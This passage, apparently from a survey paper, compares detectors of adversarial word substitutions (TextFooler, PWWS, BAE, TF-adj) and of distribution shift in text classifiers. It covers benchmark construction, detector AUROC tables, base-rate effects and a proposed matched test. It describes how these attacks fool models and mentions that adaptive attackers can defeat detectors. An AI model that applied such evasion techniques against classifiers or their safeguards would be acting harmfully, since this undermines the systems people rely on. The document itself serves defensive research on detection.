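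The differences on grammar may be partly noise. The dataset has only 30 abnormal sentences, and if the test set includes half of the 270 normal ones, an AUROC of about 75% has a standard error of around five points. Testing every rule on the same sentences makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a gap of three or four points is still weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

Better word scores and better pooling both contribute to DiFA's lead over TokenCore, but how much each contributes depends on the measure. When both methods pool by the mean, DiFA's average AUROC for texts is 83.0%, compared with TokenCore's 73.4%. Learned pooling adds another 4.2 points, so most of the gain in AUROC comes from the word scores. By AUPRC, DiFA with the mean is worse than TokenCore (37.7% compared with 40.6%), so the whole advantage comes from changing the pooling. The results differ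 because AUPRC depends heavily on the texts at the top of the ranking, and a single very strange word can put a text there only if the pooling doesn't dilute its score.

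## How detectors are tested on replaced words

In most papers on replaced words, researchers test detectors the same way. They run an attack against a classifier, keep the altered texts that fool it, mix them with clean texts and measure how well a detector separates the two. Yoo and colleagues released a large collection of such altered texts with RDE, their density detector, and Zhu and colleagues used the collection in 2026 to compare seven detectors.

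### The RDE benchmark

The clean texts come from IMDB, Yelp, AG News and SST-2. Yoo and colleagues attacked four classifiers with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, using TextAttack, an open-source toolkit of published attacks. Two are fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and the other two are older kinds of neural network. Yoo and colleagues stored the altered texts so that other researchers wouldn't have to repeat the attacks, which are slow. TF-adj took up to 44 hours to process 5,000 IMDB reviews.

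A test set can combine clean and altered texts in two ways:

- *Separate texts.* Draw two groups, A and B, with no texts in common. Attack the texts in A that the classifier labels correctly, and keep the successes. Use B as the clean texts.
- *Paired texts.* Draw one group, attack it in the same way, and use the same group as the clean texts. Every altered text then has its original in the test.

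The main results for RDE use separate texts, with about as many altered texts as clean ones. With paired texts, the ratio of altered to clean texts depends largely on the attack's success rate. For TF-adj against BERT on IMDB, the ratio is about one to nine.

Both arrangements discard failed attacks. The clean texts include some that the classifier labels wrongly, which is realistic because a working system would receive such texts too.

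Larger collections filter their attacks in the same way. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) ran twelve attacks on three classifiers and six datasets and kept the 1.5 million attempts that changed a correct label to a wrong one. It also put all versions of a source text in the same part of the data, so that a detector isn't tested on a text after training on another version of it.

### Seven detectors on the same attacks

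Zhu and colleagues used three of the four datasets and only the BERT classifier. Each table cell gives the AUROC in percent for AG News, IMDB and Yelp, in that order. "Plain Gaussian" is density estimation without RDE's two refinements.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 88.6 / 75.1 / 76.8 | 86.9 / 69.5 / 74.8 | 66.3 / 65.0 / 66.5 | 65.9 / 68.5 / 62.7 |
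| FGWS | 84.2 / 87.3 / 87.6 | 91.0 / 90.8 / 91.0 | 71.6 / 70.9 / 70.3 | 72.9 / 78.4 / 82.3 |
| Plain Gaussian | 93.5 / 94.4 / 65.1 | 91.8 / 92.3 / 66.3 | 91.2 / 93.6 / 66.3 | 90.8 / 95.8 / 66.0 |
| RDE | 97.1 / 96.6 / 96.3 | 95.6 / 94.5 / 94.4 | 95.3 / 95.6 / 95.3 | 95.4 / 98.0 / 94.9 |
| GradMask | 96.4 / 96.0 / 97.9 | 95.6 / 95.6 / 97.3 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 97.4 | 93.7 / 95.9 / 98.2 |
| WDR | 97.2 / 95.9 / 97.5 | 96.9 / 95.3 / 96.7 | 95.8 / 95.7 / 97.2 | 96.3 / 96.8 / 96.6 |
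| RTD-Guard | 98.4 / 98.3 / 98.5 | 98.3 / 98.0 / 98.6 | 97.8 / 98.1 / 98.3 | 97.5 / 96.5 / 98.9 |

The perplexity detector's score ranges from 88.6% for TextFooler on AG News to 62.7% for TF-adj on Yelp. It probably does well on the former because TextFooler changes so much of a short text. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that the benchmark's TextFooler attacks on BERT replaced 23% of the words in AG News items, or about 9 of 39, while PWWS replaced 18%. That many strange words noticeably raise a short text's average surprisal. IMDB reviews are about four times as long, and perplexity does worse on them. BAE picks words that suit the context and TF-adj allows only very close substitutes, so perplexity does poorly against both regardless of text length.

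These counts also make the benchmark a poor test of detecting single replaced words, because a detector that responds only to several strange words can still get a high score.

FGWS reaches about 91% against PWWS on every dataset but only 70% to 72% against BAE, whose replacements needn't be rare.

The plain Gaussian falls from above 90% to about 66% on Yelp. Zhu and colleagues report the same Yelp figures for PWWS and BAE on all three of their measures, which looks like a copying mistake. But Yoo and colleagues' own Yelp values were nearly the same, so the drop is probably real. When they used RoBERTa's vectors instead of BERT's, the plain Gaussian reached between 94.5% and 96.3%, so it isn't weak on Yelp reviews in general.

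#### A comparison run by one competitor

RTD-Guard has the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 columns of results, but Zhu and colleagues both developed it and ran the comparison. It leads the next-best detector by 0.6 to 2.4 points, and they give no margins of error.

Yoo and colleagues, who developed RDE, report a higher AUROC for it than the one in the table in 10 of the 12 cases, by up to 2.1 points. Using their figures instead would make only a small difference. RTD-Guard would still lead in ten cases, but it would tie with RDE on AG News against TF-adj and remain behind it on IMDB against TF-adj. Yoo and colleagues didn't test WDR or GradMask, so their results can't be used to check the table's figures for those two detectors.

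Zhu and colleagues also don't say whether they used separate or paired texts. They list an accuracy of 99.0% for the IMDB classifier, whereas Yoo and colleagues give 91.9% for BERT on the same dataset. The 99.0% could be a misprint. If it is instead high because the clean reviews in the test were unusually easy to classify, detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence would raise fewer false alarms in the test than in practice.

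I trust the large gaps in the table, such as the one between perplexity and RDE, much more than the order of the top four detectors.

### Only successful attacks count

The benchmark excludes failed attacks, which make up most of the attempts when BAE is used on AG News. BERT labels 94.2% of the 7,600 test items correctly, so there are about 7,160 to attack. BAE succeeds on 14% of these, or about 1,000, and fails on the other 6,160 or so.

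RTD-Guard catches 98.1% of the successful attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it can't distinguish failed attempts from clean text, it will flag only 10% of the failed attempts. It would then flag about 980 successes and 616 failures, or 22% of all of BAE's attempts. This estimate is pessimistic because some failed attempts may still be detectable.

The selection is even stronger for TF-adj, which succeeds on 5% of AG News items. RTD-Guard catches 100% of TF-adj's successful attacks at the same false-alarm rate, but the whole dataset contains at most about 360. On SST-2, TF-adj produced so few successes (about 80 from 1,700 sentences) that Yoo and colleagues left it out of their results.

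The filter particularly favours WDR, GradMask, RTD-Guard and density detectors such as RDE, whose scores all depend on how the replaced words affect the classifier.

Discarding failed attacks suits a system that only needs correct labels, but not one that has to find every altered text. RDE's AUROC dropped when Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks, but later researchers have mostly kept the easier test without them. Tuck and Verma, for instance, use only successful attacks, with equal numbers of clean and altered texts.

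### Many of the replacements are poor

The attacks in the benchmark often change the meaning of a text, although they are supposed to preserve it. PWWS, for example, takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the writer intended. "Recommend" can mean "commend" or "urge", but a film reviewer wouldn't write "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in AG News items. Only about 20% matched the intended sense, while 75% were synonyms of the word in another sense.

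The percentages are estimates because Chiang and Lee used software to decide which sense of a word the writer intended. Their examples are consistent with the estimates. To avoid cherry-picking, they printed the first and last successful attack of each kind on AG News. In one, PWWS changes "analyzed his blood" to "analyzed his lineage". In another, TextFooler changes "stricken parent firm Federal Mogul" to "bereaved parenting corporations Canada Mogul".

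A detector could catch phrases like these simply because they are bad English. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it can detect a word or two changed by a careful human writer.

Chiang and Lee found a related problem with TF-adj, the strictest attack. It often just changes the form of a word, such as a verb's ending, and its grammar checker misses many of the resulting errors. This contradicts the conclusion in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the checker keeps TF-adj's replacements from introducing grammatical errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, the checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors. People don't easily notice TF-adj's changes either. When asked whether a computer had altered a text, they were right 58.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

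*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that 34.7% of the reviews in which people had replaced words contained more grammatical errors than the originals. Among the automatic attacks, BAE left the most errors, at 15.0 per review compared with 11.0 to 11.7 for the others. BAE is also one of the two attacks that are hardest to detect using perplexity, so poor grammar doesn't necessarily make a text improbable to a language model.

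Some replacements also change the correct label. Asthana and colleagues asked five people to rate each of 5,581 altered texts, and the original label still applied to 67.6% of them. For film reviews, the share was 52.4% on IMDB and 50.7% on SST-2. Their attacks overlap only partly with those in the RDE benchmark, so the shares may differ there.

In one example, an attack changes "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier's label changes from negative to positive. The test counts this as a successful attack, although positive is now the correct label. A reviewer could have written the same sentence, so no detector can flag the altered version while passing the reviewer's.

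### Rare words without an attack

None of the altered texts in the benchmark contains a rare word chosen at random, so a high score could mean either that a detector detects unusual words or that it detects words chosen to damage the classifier's prediction. Mozes and colleagues included random synonyms when they tested FGWS, but they too counted only the texts in which the synonyms changed the label.

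A direct test would be easy to build. For each attacked text, an experimenter could make a control version by replacing the same number of words with equally rare synonyms, without searching for ones that change the classifier's label, and keep it whether or not the label changes. If a detector caught the attacked versions much more often than the controls, most of its success would come from the replacements' effect on the classifier.

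Honest rare vocabulary needs a separate test, because an average false-alarm rate can hide it. Suppose 5% of clean reviews use unusual technical terms, and a detector flags 60% of those but only 7.4% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 7.4% ≈ 10%

This detector would meet the usual 10% limit while rejecting most reviews by people with specialist knowledge. The benchmark's clean texts surely include some rare words, but the results don't include a separate count of false alarms for them. The word-labelled datasets that Cao and colleagues released with TokenCore don't target rare vocabulary either.

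Researchers could group the clean texts they already have by the frequency of their rarest words and report the false-alarm rate for each group. We expect the rate for FGWS to rise steeply in the group with the rarest words. The rate for RTD-Guard might not, because masking a rare name often leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

### Other classifiers and informed attackers

The comparison of seven detectors uses only one victim model, BERT, which dates from 2018. The choice of model can greatly affect the results, as the plain Gaussian detector did much better on Yelp with RoBERTa.

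WDR's accuracy also varies with the victim model. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested it on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, half of them altered by PWWS, so guessing would give 50%. WDR's accuracy was 77.1% with RoBERTa as the victim and 75.6% with T5, but only 60.2% with BERT and 55.5% with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. FGWS stayed between 81.8% and 83.7% on the same reviews. It therefore beat WDR with all four victims, whereas WDR beats FGWS in every column of Zhu and colleagues' table.

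Stored attacks also can't adapt to a detector. Yoo and colleagues ran theirs before Zhu and colleagues built RTD-Guard, so the comparison covers only attackers who don't know that a detector exists, or who ignore it. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which attackers with partial knowledge of a detector easily defeated it. In their own tests, RDE's AUROC fell when the attacks were more persistent. Rusert found that an attacker can make detectors unreliable even while the classifier they protect keeps giving correct answers.

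### How many alarms would be real

About half the texts in the main tests are altered, but in most real systems the share would presumably be much smaller. RTD-Guard catches 97.5% of TextFooler's attacks on AG News at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose 1 text in 100 is perturbed and the system receives 10,000 texts:

- 100 are perturbed, and the detector flags 97.5 of them on average.
- 9,900 are clean, and it flags 990 of those.
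- The share of flagged texts that are perturbed is 97.5 / (97.5 + 990), or about 9%.

So about ten of every eleven alarms would be false, even though the detector catches almost every perturbed text. If the system discards every text the detector flags, it loses a tenth of its unperturbed texts to remove a hundred perturbed ones.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of perturbed texts. The last column shows the results if the detector still caught 97.5% of perturbed texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is optimistic, because a detector with a stricter threshold normally catches fewer attacks.

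| Share of texts that are perturbed | Flagged texts that are perturbed, 10% false alarms | Flagged texts that are perturbed, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of altered texts in a test, so it can't show how many of a detector's flags would be false alarms when altered texts are rare. F1 does depend on that share. When Yoo and colleagues moved from a balanced test to the paired one, with about nine clean reviews for each altered one, RDE's AUROC against the TF-adj attack barely changed (98.7% and 98.6%), but its F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%. FGWS's F1 fell to 60.1%. RDE still caught 98.8% of the attacks, so its lower F1 means that only about 59% of the reviews it flagged had been altered.

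In 2022, Yoo and colleagues wrote that the 10% limit should become stricter as detectors improved. Zhu and colleagues still used 10% in 2026, and they don't report how many attacks any of the seven detectors would catch at 1%.

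## How the same detectors fare on sentence-level shift

Researchers have mostly tested different detectors on replaced words than on texts from other sources. For the latter, they usually test a language model's perplexity, the classifier's confidence and distances between vectors.

### Perplexity against confidence on 14 pairs of datasets

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares two detectors, the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the normal texts and the top-label probability of a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same texts. The two models are about the same size, so neither detector benefits from a much larger model.

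Twelve of the 14 pairs are background shifts. Six of these are between collections of reviews, and six are between collections of sentence pairs, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The other two of the 14 are semantic shifts, where the OOD texts belong to topics missing from training.

| Normal texts | OOD texts | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Change in classifier accuracy (points) |
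|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 97.9% | 66.2% | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | −6.3 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 86.6% | 61.8% | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | +2.2 |
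| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 |
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | – |
| Wikipedia, 4 topics | Wikipedia, 10 other topics | 75.4% | 88.8% | – |

Perplexity outperforms confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs, with an average AUROC of 88% compared with 67%. Confidence does much better on both semantic pairs, but two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule.

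The last column helps explain the confidence scores. Confidence had an AUROC between 75.6% and 85.9% in the five background pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and between 45.1% and 67.1% in the other seven. So confidence mostly detects texts that are difficult for the classifier, whatever their source. If a classifier labels Yelp reviews as accurately as film reviews, there may be little reason to flag them.

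Length or formatting may account for some of perplexity's success. Its AUROC is above 96% on all four pairs that include SST-2, but 77.9% and 86.6% on the two pairs that combine IMDb and Yelp. SST-2 texts average about 10 words, while IMDb and Yelp reviews average more than 100.

### Why each detector has its own kind of shift

Arora and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the best possible classifier and the true density are known. Each text is a list of 200 independent numbers with variance 1. In one version, 40 are semantic, with a mean of 1 for one label and −1 for the other. The remaining 160 are background, with a mean of 0 for both labels.

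The best classifier adds up the 40 semantic numbers and ignores the rest. A density detector measures the squared distance from the nearest label's centre, using all 200. Treating both scores as roughly normally distributed, their AUROCs for three invented changes are:

| Change | Confidence | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Half the semantic numbers fall to a mean of 0 | 99% | 75% |
| All 160 background numbers rise by 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
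| One background number rises by 3 | 50% | 62% |

Density does poorly on the semantic change because most of what it measures is irrelevant to that change. The change adds only one standard deviation, 20, to a squared distance that averages 200 in normal texts. Confidence does not depend on the background numbers, which helps here but makes it useless for detecting the other two changes.

Arora and colleagues varied the size of the shift in two experiments on real text. To vary the background shift, they added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to film sentences, using Wikipedia for the normal set and online comments for the OOD set. Perplexity became more effective as the additions got longer. To vary the semantic shift, they moved more and more news topics out of training, which made confidence more effective.

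A larger RoBERTa nearly closed the gap with perplexity when the normal texts were IMDb reviews and the OOD texts were Yelp reviews. Arora and colleagues speculate that larger classifiers also represent some background features. If so, which kinds of shift each detector catches better depends partly on model size.

### Challenge data

The two detectors were also tested on eight *challenge sets*, which researchers build to expose a model's weaknesses. Some change only a word or a phrase, so they are closer to word replacement than the 14 pairs are.

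| Challenge set | What changes | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | New sentence pairs written from templates | 98.3% | 55.0% |
| Edited IMDb reviews | People make minimal edits that reverse the label | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| Spelling error | One word of the first sentence is misspelt | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" is added | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" is added | 42.4% | 61.7% |
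| Length mismatch | "and true is true" is added five times | 19.6% | 51.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs that require arithmetic | 27.5% | 75.8% |
| Antonym | The second sentence repeats the first with an antonym | 4.5% | 55.3% |

Perplexity works well only on HANS, where whole sentences follow unfamiliar templates. Its AUROC on the antonym pairs is 4.5%, which means they nearly always have lower perplexity than normal pairs. Flagging texts with unusually low perplexity would catch most of them, but it would also flag legitimate repetition.

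The antonym set resembles word replacement, but its input contains both the original sentence and the altered copy. The model can predict most of the copy from the original, which lowers perplexity. When a detector receives only an altered review, the replacement should raise perplexity.

The spelling set is closer, but its AUROC is below 50%, even though misspelling a word should make a text less probable. This suggests that the misspelt pairs also differ from the normal ones in some other way. Comparing each pair with its own misspelt version would remove that difference.

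None of the eight sets comes from a search for words that fool the classifier under test. They also include texts that the classifier still labels correctly, whereas the usual tests of adversarial substitution keep only successful attacks. The 57.7% for confidence on misspellings therefore isn't comparable with masking detectors' scores above 90% on replaced words.

### Eight detectors that use the classifier

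In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) compared eight detectors that work with an already trained classifier, in this case RoBERTa. For semantic shift, they trained the classifier on newsgroup posts about one subject (computers, politics or sports) and tested it on posts about the other two. For background shift, they used the same three review datasets as Arora and colleagues. Each average below covers six pairs of training and test data.

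| Detector | What it uses | Semantic shift, average AUROC | Background shift, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The top label's probability | 93% | 82% |
| Energy | The logits | 96% | 81% |
| ReAct | The output after capping unusually large internal values | 96% | 82% |
| KL-Matching | How far the probabilities are from each label's usual pattern | 78% | 50% |
| GradNorm | The size of the gradients in the last layer | 95% | 72% |
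| DICE | The output after removing some of the weights | 53% | 48% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to stored training vectors | 97% | 92% |
| ViM | The text's vector and the logits together | 98% | 91% |

Every detector did worse on background shift than on semantic shift. But the choice of datasets probably exaggerates the difference, because posts about computers and politics share so little vocabulary. Baran and colleagues also tested a subtler semantic shift, with news headlines from seven categories as normal texts and headlines from ten others as OOD. The best detector scored 80.1% there, lower than nearest neighbours scored on any of the six background pairs.

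With the same headline classifier, nearest neighbours easily detected distant texts, reaching an AUROC of 99.6% on texts in other languages, 99.8% on IMDb reviews and 92.9% on tweets.

#### Shuffled words

In another test, Baran and colleagues pooled all the words from each news category and built new "headlines" by drawing words at random, keeping the original lengths. This disrupts sentences more than shuffling the words within a single headline, because neighbouring words may come from different articles.

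On shuffled headlines from the seven familiar categories, the eight detectors had AUROCs between 50.6% and 67.6%, although a person would see at once that these headlines are nonsense. Shuffling made headlines from the ten unfamiliar categories easier to detect, and the AUROC of nearest neighbours rose from 80.1% to 88.7%. Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifier largely treats a text as an unordered collection of words, so it still classifies a random string of sports vocabulary as sports.

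If these detectors can miss a whole headline of misplaced words, they should be even more likely to miss a single replacement word that is familiar but misplaced. A language model's perplexity would probably flag many of the shuffled headlines, but it wasn't among the eight detectors.

### Two studies of the same six pairs

Both studies trained RoBERTa classifiers of the same size on the same three review datasets, so their results can be set side by side:

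| Normal → OOD | Perplexity | Confidence in Arora and colleagues | Confidence in Baran and colleagues | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 97.9% | 66.2% | 83.2% | 87.2% | 83.9% |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 75.7% | 87.8% | 80.1% |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| IMDb → Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 76.0% | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 91.6% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
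| Yelp → IMDb | 86.6% | 61.8% | 79.5% | 84.7% | 88.6% |

The confidence columns differ by up to 18 points, although the detector and the type of model are the same. Arora and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, while Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100 and stopped when the results no longer improved. Differences in training or in the samples of reviews must explain the gap, so a ten-point difference between detectors from separate papers is little evidence that one is better.

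The argument that a classifier carries no information about background holds for an ideal classifier's probabilities, but the table also shows that it doesn't extend to the vector h behind them. Nearest neighbours average 92% on these pairs, about the same as perplexity. The two methods do well on different pairs. Perplexity is 11 points better when SST-2 is normal and Yelp is OOD, while nearest neighbours are 20 points better when IMDb is normal and Yelp is OOD.

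### Vectors before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier keeps the features that help predict the labels and can discard the rest. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) found that fine-tuning helps detect semantic shift but makes background shift much harder to detect. Its detector, GNOME, therefore combines scores from the model before and after fine-tuning.

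Uppaal and colleagues measured distances between vectors from the pretrained model, without fine-tuning it. They reported near-perfect detection of whole texts from a different domain, with an FPR95 of 0% in many cases. But a vector that summarises a 200-word review may change little when "uproarious" replaces "hilarious", especially since the model has not been fine-tuned to respond to words of praise.

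For large language models, *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses both versions of the model in a likelihood ratio:

LR(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

A low value means that fine-tuning on the normal texts barely raised the probability of x, or lowered it. Suppose fine-tuning on film reviews lowers the average surprisal of a new film review from 2.8 to 2.0 but raises that of a recipe from 2.2 to 2.6. The two then differ by 0.6 per token in surprisal under the fine-tuned model alone, but by 1.2 in the ratio, because the ratio also corrects for recipes being easier to predict in general.

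That correction could hide a replaced word. If "uproarious" has a surprisal of 9.5 before fine-tuning and 9.2 after, it adds only 0.3 to the ratio, even though it is by far the strangest word in the sentence. The surprisals of names and technical terms would also cancel. The ratio should therefore be better at detecting shifts of source than rare synonyms, much like SLOR, which corrects for word frequency.

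### Misspelling a chosen share of the words

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories that GPT-4 had written. These stories should contain almost no typing errors. The researchers then misspelt a chosen share of the words, making one error per word by swapping neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key or changing capitals. The model reads one character at a time, so a misspelling doesn't change how it splits a word into tokens.

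Their detector uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features, which Suresh and colleagues call concepts. If x is a token's vector, z_i is the strength of concept i and x̂ is the rebuilt vector, the score is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

where s is the median rebuilding error on training data and p_i is how often concept i is active there. A concept active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, while one active half the time has a weight of 0. The score is therefore high when the vector is hard to rebuild or needs unusual concepts. Suresh and colleagues call it an energy score, but it has nothing to do with the energy computed from logits.

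| Score | AUROC, 20% of words misspelt | AUROC, 80% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Entropy | 57.3% | 78.4% |

All three scores do much better when most words are wrong. Suresh and colleagues didn't report an AUROC for a single misspelling, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The number of active concepts grows almost in proportion to the share of misspelt words. If the score also grows in proportion and its spread stays the same, an AUROC of 81.5% at 20% implies about 59% at 5% and 52% at 1%. This score could then barely detect one misspelling in a 100-word story, because it averages over the text.

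At 20%, the three scores also have very little correlation with each other (below 0.09 in size), so combining them might help.

Suresh and colleagues applied the same model and score to whole texts in other styles. On average, normal stories scored 528, modern poems 558, stories with half their words misspelt 569 and Shakespeare 600. Misspelling half the words in a story therefore raised the average score more than switching to modern poems did. The scores of individual modern poems overlapped more with those of normal stories than the scores of Shakespeare's texts did.

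A few errors can still lower a model's accuracy. Misspelling 5% of the words reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano's from 91.3% to 86.5%. The size of Llama's drop may be specific to that test. On a version designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, Llama's accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with 75% of the words misspelt.

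### Synonyms, antonyms and unseen topics in one study

*Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests the same detectors on replaced words and on larger shifts. Its texts belong to networks, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and the classifier combines each text's vector with those of the texts linked to it. The test collection, TextTopoOOD, includes texts in which words are replaced with random synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, some of which also contain character errors. For example, "the new and old reddit design" becomes "th fres and old rdedit plaan".

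These AUROCs are from Citeseer, a network of papers represented by their titles and abstracts. TNT-OOD, the detector Wang and colleagues developed, also checks whether a text fits its place in the network.

| Shift | Mahalanobis | Confidence | Energy | TNT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 12.4% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| Antonyms | 10.9% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| Texts swapped between papers in the same class | 63.3% | 56.5% | 59.8% | 75.9% |
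| Texts swapped between papers in different classes | 61.4% | 85.2% | 85.6% | 93.1% |
| Classes missing from training, similar to known ones | 27.0% | 78.9% | 73.4% | 83.3% |

Confidence and energy detected the replaced words far better than the unseen classes. This difference disappeared on Cora, another citation network, where energy had an AUROC of 85.4% on synonyms and 80.4% to 87.2% on unseen classes, depending on which classes were missing. So neither kind of shift is harder to detect in general.

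Antonyms and synonyms have nearly the same scores, so reversing the meaning made little difference. This is consistent with detectors responding more to the disruption of the text, including the character errors, than to its meaning, but the results can't separate the two causes.

Mahalanobis distance did much worse than chance on replaced words, usually ranking altered papers as more normal than unaltered ones. A garbled abstract may produce a vector close to the centre of the training data. RDE, which uses a refined Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs above 94% on adversarial substitutions in the word-level benchmark, but those substitutions had all moved the text across a decision boundary, which random replacements needn't do.

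In the rows with swapped texts, each swapped text is a genuine abstract, so its words are normal and only its links look out of place. A detector that uses only the text should score about 50% on these rows.

### Which detectors have faced which shift

The next table summarises the tests described so far. "No" means that none of these studies included that test.

| Detector family | Tests with changed words | Tests with whole texts from elsewhere | Both in one study |
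|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (FGWS) | Adversarial and random synonyms | No | No |
| Perplexity of the whole text | Adversarial synonyms, single misspellings | Yes | Yes, with misspellings |
| Scores for single words (ONION, oddballness) | Inserted trigger words, learners' errors | No | No |
| Masking (WDR, GradMask, RTD-Guard, GPS) | Adversarial substitutions | No | No |
| Confidence and energy | Misspellings, random synonyms and antonyms | Yes | Yes |
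| Distance and density (RDE, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours) | Adversarial and random synonyms, misspellings | Yes | Yes, for Mahalanobis |
| Smoothness between layers (BLOOD) | No | Yes | No |
| Attention pooling (AP-OOD) | No | Yes | No |
| Pooled word scores (TokenCore, SIM, DiFA) | Gibberish, negative wording, grammatical errors | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Misspellings | Yes | Yes |

The masking detectors performed best in the comparison on replaced words, but they were not tested in these studies on texts from another source. If a film classifier is given a recipe, its arbitrary label might stay the same whichever words the detector masks, and the detector would then miss the recipe.

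Even when one study tests both word-level and sentence-level shift, the texts differ in more than how widely the change is spread. Shakespeare differs from a misspelt children's story in vocabulary, grammar and subject, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to one cause.

### A matched test

A fairer comparison would start from the same texts and change one thing at a time:

1. Choose a fixed set of clean texts of several lengths. Set each detector's cut-off on separate clean texts and keep it for every condition.
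2. Replace 1, 2, 4 and 8 words of each text, and continue until every word with a suitable substitute has changed.
3. Make each version in three ways: with random synonyms, with synonyms chosen to be rare, and with synonyms chosen by an attack. Keep every text, whether or not the classifier's label changes, and record the label.
4. For each altered text, produce many rewrites of the original in another style. Keep one whose total surprisal has risen by the same amount but whose individual words are only slightly unusual.
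5. Report the detection rate separately for each number of words, each way of choosing them and each outcome for the label.

The attack needs a special rule: it has to carry on after the label changes, until it has replaced the required number of words.

Step 4 is what makes the two kinds of shift comparable. In the earlier idealised text of 100 tokens, each replaced word raised one score by 5. Spreading the same total evenly over all 100 tokens, with 5% false alarms, gives these detection rates:

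| Words replaced | Mean, either version | Maximum, replaced words | Maximum, same total spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 96% | 6% |
| 2 | 26% | nearly 100% | 7% |
| 4 | 64% | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 8 | 99% | nearly 100% | 18% |

The mean can't distinguish the two versions, so any difference in a real detector's results would come from how it responds to concentrated changes. In real text, names and other words that naturally score high would lower the maximum's figures.

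With 500 source texts, a detection rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Testing five amounts of replacement and three ways of choosing words would require 7,500 altered texts and as many rewrites. The attacks would take most of the computing time, and someone would have to check the rewrites by hand, since a rewrite that changes the meaning could also change the correct label.
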